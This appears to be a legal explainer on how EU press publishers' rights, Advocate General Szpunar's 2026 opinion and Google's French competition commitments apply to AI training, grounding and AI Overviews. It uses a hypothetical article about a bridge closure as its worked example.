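> For forty years the Saint-Aubin bridge has carried the town's lorries and school buses. On Monday, engineers sent to trace a rattle found a crack as long as a man's arm, and the prefect shut the bridge within the hour. Repairs will take at least nine months and cost about 4.2 million euros.

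In the other version, the model reports the same news in its own words:

The Saint-Aubin bridge closed on Monday after engineers investigating a strange noise found a crack about 70 centimetres long. The prefect ordered the closure within an hour. The 40-year-old bridge carries lorries and school buses, which will now need another route. Repairs should cost around 4.2 million euros and will take at least nine months.

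### Training the model

If Google trained its model on the newspaper's site, it copied the whole article, and it did so whichever summary the model later wrote.

One argument for applying the right to training is that Article 15 lets publishers control the reproduction of their publications, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that training involves reproducing protected works. The directive's exception for text and data mining also lists Article 15 among the rights it limits, which would hardly be necessary if mining could never infringe that right.

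The main argument against applying the right to AI training is that Article 15 covers only the "online use" of press publications. Szpunar does not think training is an online use, because it takes place before the service answers anyone. He also saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so he considers the questions on training hypothetical.

Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) go further, arguing in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training as such is not reproduction, because a model records statistical patterns rather than an author's expression. Google funded their study. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues instead that training may involve reproduction. The argument about patterns is more convincing for the finished model than for the copies a company makes beforehand. Even for the finished model, memorised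 text weakens the argument, and a judge asked about it at the hearing. Google's lawyer acknowledged that there is no way to completely rule out a statistical system repeating such text, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles, as Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News.

Even if training does fall under the right, the exception for text and data mining may permit it. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone, including a company, to copy works for automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Szpunar thinks this generally covers the training of language models. The exception has two conditions, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises from the opinion:

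- The company must have lawful access to the work, so it may not use pirate sites or get round technical protection.
- The rightsholder must not have opted out. For material online, the opt-out must be in machine-readable form.

EU law also limits every copyright exception to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder. This limit is probably the publishers' best argument against Szpunar's reading, because AI companies already pay some publishers for training material. Szpunar acknowledges that this licensing market exists and that free training would reduce publishers' income from it, but still thinks the exception applies.

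Much then depends on the opt-out. Szpunar accepts a robots.txt instruction as an opt-out and mentions Google-Extended by name. He thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. But Google trained the model behind Bard before it introduced Google-Extended, and crawlers at the time probably could not read terms of use reliably. Many publishers therefore could not opt out of the training they now object to without leaving Google Search.

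On Szpunar's reading, the newspaper in the example could object to training only if it had opted out in time or Google had obtained the article unlawfully. This is the least settled part of the opinion, because Szpunar described some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional and the Court may not answer those questions.

### Fetching the article to ground an answer

Szpunar considers grounding to be an online use of a press publication, because an online service draws on the article to answer its users. He also accepts that grounding may involve technical copies of the article.

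Those copies may not need a licence. EU copyright law permits some temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process, serve a lawful use and have no independent economic value. A company can argue that this exception covers a copy that exists for a few seconds and that no reader sees. A publisher can answer that the copy does have economic value, because without it the model could not answer questions about Monday's news.

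Szpunar takes a position between the two. Under his test, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026) summarises, a chatbot's use of an article falls within the publisher's right to control copying in either of two situations:

1. The chatbot got access to the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall or a block on scraping.
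2. The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

For the free article about the bridge, only the second situation matters. Google copies the same 600 words for both summaries, but whether that copying is lawful would depend on what the model writes afterwards. A publisher that wants to charge for access therefore cannot tell from the copying alone whether it is owed anything.

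If Google got round a paywall, even a reworded summary would infringe the right. But if the newspaper lets Google's crawler read subscriber-only articles so that they appear in search results, Google has not got round the paywall. It is less clear whether ignoring an opt-out would count as unlawful access, since a crawler can still read a page despite a robots.txt instruction to stay away.

Google might also rely on the text-and-data-mining exception for grounding, because the directive's definition of mining covers many kinds of automated analysis. The publisher's machine-readable opt-out would then matter for grounding too. One objection is that grounding is used to tell a reader what an article reports, whereas training is used to find patterns across millions of texts.

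The exclusion of very short extracts is unlikely to help Google at this stage if the model processes a copy of the whole article, even if the answer is short. Google has a better argument if the newspaper has used max-snippet to limit it to 100 characters.

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use. Szpunar rejected the argument because the bots that collect pages for Google's chatbot also collect them for its search engine. A publisher that blocks them may suffer in search results, so leaving them unblocked does not show consent. His reasoning also makes it harder for Google to treat silence as permission for AI summaries, which include every site by default.

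### Showing the newspaper's own words

The newspaper's strongest claim is against the verbatim summary, which reproduces a tenth of the article, including the joke about complaints and the comparison with a man's arm. In the Hungarian case, Like Company argued that the chatbot's answers went beyond the exclusion for isolated words and very short extracts, according to Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on Copyright Rules Applying to AI Chatbot* (2025).

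But even this claim might not succeed. The summary has about 340 characters, only slightly more than the roughly 300 in the snippets Google showed before 2019, and no court has decided whether those snippets were very short extracts. Szpunar's second situation resembles the French law's test of whether an extract makes it unnecessary to read the article, although he also requires the article's expression to be recognisable.

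The article's expression is easy to recognise in the verbatim summary. Whether the summary replaces the article depends on the reader. A driver who wants to know if the bridge is open needs nothing more, while a resident who wants to know who missed the crack still has to read the other 540 words. Szpunar's test might therefore produce different results for different questions about the same article, unless the Court assumes a typical reader.

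Szpunar thinks a chatbot generally also infringes the publisher's right to control whether an article is made available to the public when the article's expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to questions on the subject. One verbatim answer would not prove a systematic pattern, so the newspaper would have to ask the question many times and keep the results. Only a publisher with some technical staff could easily do this.

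Google could still avoid liability. Szpunar would hold a provider responsible if this kind of use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to prevent such use credibly and effectively. Bard's filter against recognisable press text might count as such a measure. If the filter usually works and the verbatim summary got through by accident, the newspaper could have no claim against Google even though its text was copied.

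### Repeating the facts in new words

Google argues that Gemini merely refers to some of the facts in an article, and that this is neither reproduction nor making available (Heise's *Text generation*). The reworded summary fits that description because it gives the crack, the closure and the cost in a different order and uses none of the newspaper's phrases.

Szpunar agrees that such an answer is free, because the right protects the investment in producing a publication without giving publishers a monopoly on the news. With such a monopoly, the first newspaper to report the crack could charge every other newspaper for mentioning it.

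Publishers can object that much of their investment goes into finding the facts. The newspaper had to send someone to the bridge and question the prefect's office, and writing the article may have been the cheapest part. The reworded summary also satisfies the driver as well as the verbatim one, so the newspaper might lose the visit either way. This is a good argument for changing the law but a weak one for interpreting the present law, because the legislators deliberately excluded "mere facts".

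Szpunar says, however, that paraphrase does not by itself put an answer outside the right. If the model had kept the article's order and jokes but replaced each word with a synonym, a reader might still recognise the newspaper's way of telling the story. The opinion sets no measurable threshold for this, so courts would have to compare the texts case by case.

The dolphin answer probably fails the test partly because its errors, an invented pool and invented critics, made it less like the original article. This is rather odd, since a false summary can harm a newspaper's reputation more than an accurate one, but the press publishers' right does not protect reputation.

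AI summaries usually draw on several pages, which makes infringement harder to show. If an answer took one fact each from two newspapers, a government page and a radio station, it might contain no recognisable expression from any of them. Under Szpunar's test, most well-made AI summaries of ordinary news would probably fall outside the right, which would mainly cover close copies and answers based on articles behind access barriers.

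The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision by the Court could push Europe towards a "licensing economy". Multinationals from outside Europe would sell AI as a service, while the questions of creators' consent and how to share the money would remain unsolved.

### Whether publishers can really refuse

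Szpunar believes his test would leave publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately and publishers can block access to them. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18 of them. The opinion cites no competition authority, although several, including the Autorité, have examined the negotiations between Google and the press.

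Schrepel also points to a tension within the opinion. Szpunar rejects implied consent because blocking Google's bots can hurt a site in search results, but a publisher that risks losing search traffic is not in a strong position to refuse.

Google's newer controls weaken part of this criticism, because a site can now refuse grounding and, according to Google, keep its ordinary ranking. It is harder to answer Schrepel's other point, that a chatbot can replace one publisher with another but a publisher has no comparable substitute for Google.

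If nobody else had reported on the crack, the newspaper in the example could have a valuable exclusive, and could refuse to let Google use the article or ask for a high price. But as soon as a rival that allows AI summaries repeats the facts, Google can take them from the rival's page, and the press publishers' right does not let the first newspaper stop the rival or Google.

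## How the commitments and earlier rulings apply to AI summaries

No French court or regulator has yet tested AI Overviews and AI Mode against Google's 2022 commitments. According to its *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024), the Autorité de la concurrence would look at the commitments' purpose as well as their wording, an approach that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has confirmed. In an older case, the Paris Court of Appeal let the authority check whether a company had replaced banned contract clauses with new ones that had the same effect.

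Each of the seven commitments is also binding on its own, so Google could not excuse breaching one by keeping the other six. On most points, the wording of the commitments supports Google's position, although their purpose supports the Alliance's.

### Whether the commitments cover AI summaries

Google must negotiate over the reuse of protected content on all its products and services. This duty covers any such reuse in AI Overviews, which appear in Google Search, and in AI Mode, whether it is part of Search or a separate service.

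The distinction still affects how the talks run. Google has to count AI summaries in its ordinary offers if they are part of Search, but a publisher can insist on discussing them separately if they are a new service. Slides by the Autorité de la concurrence (2022) describe negotiations over existing uses as "distinct and independent" from those over Showcase or any other new service. The Alliance's demand for dedicated payment fits the view that the summaries are a new service, while Google's offer to update existing licences fits the view that they are part of Search. AI Overviews look more like a feature of Search, since they answer the same queries on the same page. AI Mode is more plausibly a new service, since it has its own interface and a running conversation.

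Whether the commitments cover the content in AI answers is a harder question. They define protected content by what publishers produce, so a newspaper article qualifies regardless of how Google uses it. The dispute is about whether an AI answer amounts to a *reprise*, the French text's word for reuse. A photograph or copied passage in an AI Overview clearly could, but a reworded account of the news might not. Under Advocate General Szpunar's test, most reworded answers would fall outside the press publishers' right. The Autorité would find it hard to interpret the commitments more broadly than the law they implement, although Google's own statement about paying for protected content in AI Overviews supports the publishers' case.

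SEPM said Google now produces information itself, and cited a Munich court's ruling of 28 May 2026 that AI Overviews are Google's own content (mind Media). This argument helps show that Google competes with newspapers, but it could also hurt the publishers by suggesting that an AI summary is a new text rather than a reuse of theirs. The Munich case has little bearing on either point because it concerned liability for defamation.

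PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* argues that the Autorité may not need to settle the scope of the right first, because the duties of good faith, transparency and non-discrimination concern how Google negotiates. In the 2024 Bard case, the Autorité found breaches without deciding whether Bard used protected content. The same approach would work for a complaint about notice or opting out, but not for a complaint that Google pays too little, since the Autorité would have to know which uses Google must pay for.

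### Good-faith talks

The Alliance mainly objects that Google launched the summaries before negotiating. Fabrice Claverie, SEPM's president, told mind Media that Google had given publishers only incomplete notice of the launch and had not negotiated with them at all. Google's best answer is that its duty to negotiate begins when a publisher sends a request, and that the commitments don't require a deal before it launches a product. According to Tyto, Google says it is still negotiating with the French press.

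Google has the stronger case on the order of events. The requirement to get permission before using press content comes from the 2019 law, whereas the first commitment concerns payment. Publishers could ask an ordinary court to enforce the law directly, but to punish Google only for launching without a licence, the Autorité would have to read the commitment as covering more than payment.

The Alliance could make a stronger case by challenging the offer itself. The 2021 decision required Google to estimate its revenue from press content item by item and to show each publisher's share. If the licence update offers a single sum for AI summaries and other uses, a newspaper can't tell how much Google is paying for the summaries. *L'Express* and *Libération* had the same problem with Showcase in 2020. The terms of the update are confidential, but the Autorité can demand them, and this part of the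 case probably depends on them.

### Data

Publishers want to know how many readers AI summaries send them and how much Google earns from the answers. Google can reply that the current list of required data has no separate line for either AI service. That is a good answer for the basic data if the list is read strictly. Changes to the list, which the Autorité de la concurrence publishes, normally take effect on 1 February, so the next ordinary chance to add AI summaries is in early 2027.

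The required figure for advertising revenue from a user's next six searches is also poorly suited to AI Mode. If a reader asks AI Mode five follow-up questions, it is unclear whether Google counts them as five more searches or as part of one long search. The counting method could noticeably change the figure for indirect revenue.

A publisher would have a much stronger case if it had asked Google for AI figures, the trustee had issued an opinion in the publisher's favour, and Google had still refused. The Alliance's published statement, which CEPIC translated, does not mention any such request.

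### The three-month offer

Suppose a publisher and an association each sent Google a complete request for talks on 22 July 2026, the day of the launch, and asked follow-up questions as soon as the data arrived. The arbitration dates below follow the timetable in Google's December 2021 draft and assume that the applicants take all the time allowed.

| Step | Single publisher | Association |
|---|---|---|
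| Google sends the basic data | 5 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Google answers follow-up questions | 26 August 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Google's offer falls due | 22 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 |
| Last day to request arbitration | 22 December 2026 | 22 December 2026 |
| Arbitrators set the payment | 22 June 2027 | 22 June 2027 |
| Last day to appeal | 22 July 2027 | 22 July 2027 |
| First term of the commitments ends | 27 July 2027 | 27 July 2027 |

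The publishers did gain some time when Google revised its proposals. The earlier draft published by the Autorité de la concurrence (2021) would have given Google 21 working days to send the basic data, which in this example means until 20 August.

The Alliance complained on 11 August. If an association had made a request at the launch, Google would have owed it the first data on 12 August and an offer more than two months after the complaint. An allegation that Google had missed either deadline would therefore have been premature on 11 August, but the Autorité can take later events into account. In the 2024 case, it counted breaches up to the date of the investigators' report, almost three months after it opened the inquiry.

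Google must update payments to licensed publishers by 1 February 2027, using figures for 2026, a year that includes the first five months of AI summaries in France. In its 2024 remedies, Google promised that these updates would cover any additional service that displays protected content. If the February figures leave out AI summaries, publishers will have a clear fact to cite in a complaint, without having to wait for arbitration.

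### Ranking, display and other business

Publishers argue that AI Overviews push their links down the page. Google can answer that it redesigned the page for everyone, while the fifth commitment covers only harm connected with the negotiations.

The Alliance could reply by citing another clause, in which Google promised to respect the Paris Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment. That judgment did not require a link to the negotiations. Google would say that the narrower wording of 2022 replaced the earlier wording, and it is probably right, because otherwise the words about that link would have no effect.

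The sixth commitment, on keeping payment talks separate from other business, is more promising for the Alliance. Google took 40 days after the launch to open its new opt-out to all sites. Until then, a newspaper without access could stay out of the answers only in ways that hurt its ordinary search results. With Bard, Google offered a separate opt-out 77 days after the French launch, and the Autorité found a breach.

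Google might show that it had given the control to every French publisher with a licence, which would largely answer this point. The Alliance called the opt-out the only alternative to the licence update, so some of its members may well have had it. If a significant number did not, a short delay would be a weak defence, because the Autorité holds that a company must apply its commitments from the first day and cannot claim time to adapt.

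### How far the Bard findings carry over

The Bard decision is the closest precedent, but Google changed its conduct on every point that mattered in it.

| | Bard, July 2023 | AI summaries, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to publishers | None about the use of their content | Letters some weeks before, without a launch date |
| Separate opt-out | None until 28 September 2023 | Available to some sites at launch, to all from 31 August |
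| Cost of refusing | Loss of the site's place in Search | Loss of links in AI answers; ordinary ranking unaffected, according to Google |
| Payment | None offered | Offered through an updated licence, on undisclosed terms |

The duty to inform applies most directly to AI summaries. Through its letters and public technical guides, Google has given publishers much more information than they had about Bard. It may not have explained, however, whether it pays for an article that the model processes but does not link to. A surprise launch date is a minor failing compared with Bard, where publishers learned of some uses of their content only through the investigation.

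The finding on opting out applies less well once the new control is available, because a publisher that refuses no longer loses the displays for which it is seeking payment. The Alliance would have to persuade the Autorité that losing visibility inside AI answers is also an unlawful penalty. That is difficult, because a site that refuses to appear in a feature will naturally not appear there.

Publishers could still challenge the opt-out control if, after they opted out, their articles kept appearing in AI answers or ranked lower in ordinary search results. They would need records from their own sites from before and after the change.

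The Bard findings in the 2024 decision did not depend on Google's failure to pay, so an offer of payment does not by itself make up for poor notice or a missing opt-out. It does make it much harder to portray Google as refusing to recognise publishers' claims. But once Google pays for AI summaries, its offer has to meet the standards of transparency, objectivity and non-discrimination that its earlier offers failed. The Alliance can try the detailed criticisms in the same decision against the new formula.

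The Autorité de la concurrence also wrote that Google should have been particularly careful about Bard because such services can make massive use of press content. Failing to inform publishers again would therefore look worse.

### The choice publishers faced in 2019 and 2026

In 2019 publishers had to grant Google a free licence to keep their snippets, and in 2026 they have to opt out to be excluded from its AI summaries. In both cases Google set the terms for the whole French press, and each newspaper had to respond alone and risked losing readers to competitors if it refused.

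In 2026, the publishers say that AI summaries send them few readers, but also that leaving the summaries reduces their visibility. Both claims can be true if the summaries have already eliminated most clicks and the links inside them recover a few. But publishers would then lose fairly little by refusing, compared with 2019, when publishers reported losing up to half of their clicks or search visits without previews.

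The amount Google offers to pay has changed more than its bargaining position. The case against it in 2019 relied heavily on its policy of paying nothing to anyone. An offer of payment removes that argument unless the sum is trivial or publishers have no chance to discuss it. The comparison with 2019 therefore supports a complaint about imposed terms much better than one about a refusal to pay.

### What the Autorité could do

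To reject the complaint, the Autorité would have to conclude that Google's duties start only with a formal request, that the opt-out was available when publishers needed it, and that the licence update explained the price properly. It could reach these conclusions without deciding whether the press publishers' right covers AI answers. After a rejection, publishers could still request new talks, go to arbitration or sue over the lack of prior permission.

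Fining Google for breaching its commitments would require less proof than a new abuse case, because the Autorité would only need evidence that Google had broken at least one of them. The opt-out delay and an unexplained price look like the best grounds, but this depends on facts that only Google and the publishers have.

At roughly the pace of its earlier cases, the Autorité would rule on the August 2026 complaint between early April and late June 2027, just before the commitments' first term ends. It took about ten months to rule on the complaints of 2020. The second fine came less than eight months after it opened its inquiry in 2023, a process that a settlement helped speed up.

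For AI summaries launched in July 2026, the Autorité would base the 10 per cent ceiling on Alphabet's highest annual turnover from 2025 onwards:

1. Alphabet reported revenue of about 403 billion dollars for 2025.
2. At 1.13 dollars to the euro, roughly the average rate that year, this is about 357 billion euros.
3. Ten per cent gives a ceiling of about 35.7 billion euros.

The 2021 fine of 500 million euros equals 1.4 per cent of that ceiling, and the 2024 fine of 250 million equals 0.7 per cent. Together they equal about 18 hours of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. The 2024 fine was 0.93 per cent of the ceiling that applied at the time, and the same share today would be about 330 million euros. The Autorité does not set fines by this ratio, but both fines were so far below the legal maximum that the maximum is a poor guide to the likely amount. A third breach might justify a larger fine, while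 a settlement would probably reduce it.

Some publishers are considering their own compensation claims, according to mind Media. A finding of breach could help them, but they would still have to prove their losses.

A new abuse case could address conduct that the commitments do not cover, such as the design of the results page. Kluwer Competition Law Blog compares the Autorité's use of the 2019 law in its first Google case with the German competition authority's Facebook case, which relied on breaches of data protection law. In both cases, each authority used another body of law to help identify an abuse. Under that approach, launching AI summaries without prior permission might count as imposing unfair terms or circumventing the 2019 law.

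The Autorité's July 2026 opinion on AI agents would provide some of the economic argument. The Autorité warned that a single AI answer can satisfy many queries and so destabilise sites that depend on advertising or subscriptions. It also saw a risk that companies would favour their own AI agents within services that others cannot avoid using. These are general observations about a market, but an abuse case would need proof of what Google did to French publishers.

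Interim measures would also require serious and immediate harm, and the Alliance's evidence is weakest on this point. The European Commission's investigation may block a parallel abuse case anyway. The Commission has consulted publishers on a Google proposal to let them refuse use of their content, according to BFM Bourse's *Google sous pression dans l'UE sur l'utilisation des contenus par son IA*. If that leads to binding rules on opting out, the Autorité will have less reason to write its own and could concentrate on payment.

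The remaining possibility is to change or renew the commitments. Renewal, which needs a reasoned decision, would preserve the trustee and arbitration but might not add anything about AI. Google offered the present text, and new duties would probably need its agreement or a new case that gave it a reason to offer them. Google has accepted that the text can change, since its 2024 remedies included a plan to request a later date for the annual payment update.

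Publishers would benefit most from separate data for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a rule on whether Google pays for articles that the model uses without linking to them, and a minimum notice period before Google launches new AI features. Google and the trustee could deal with the data in their annual review. The payment rule and the notice period would require changes to the commitments. The notice period would let the Alliance negotiate before launch, which the present text does not clearly guarantee.
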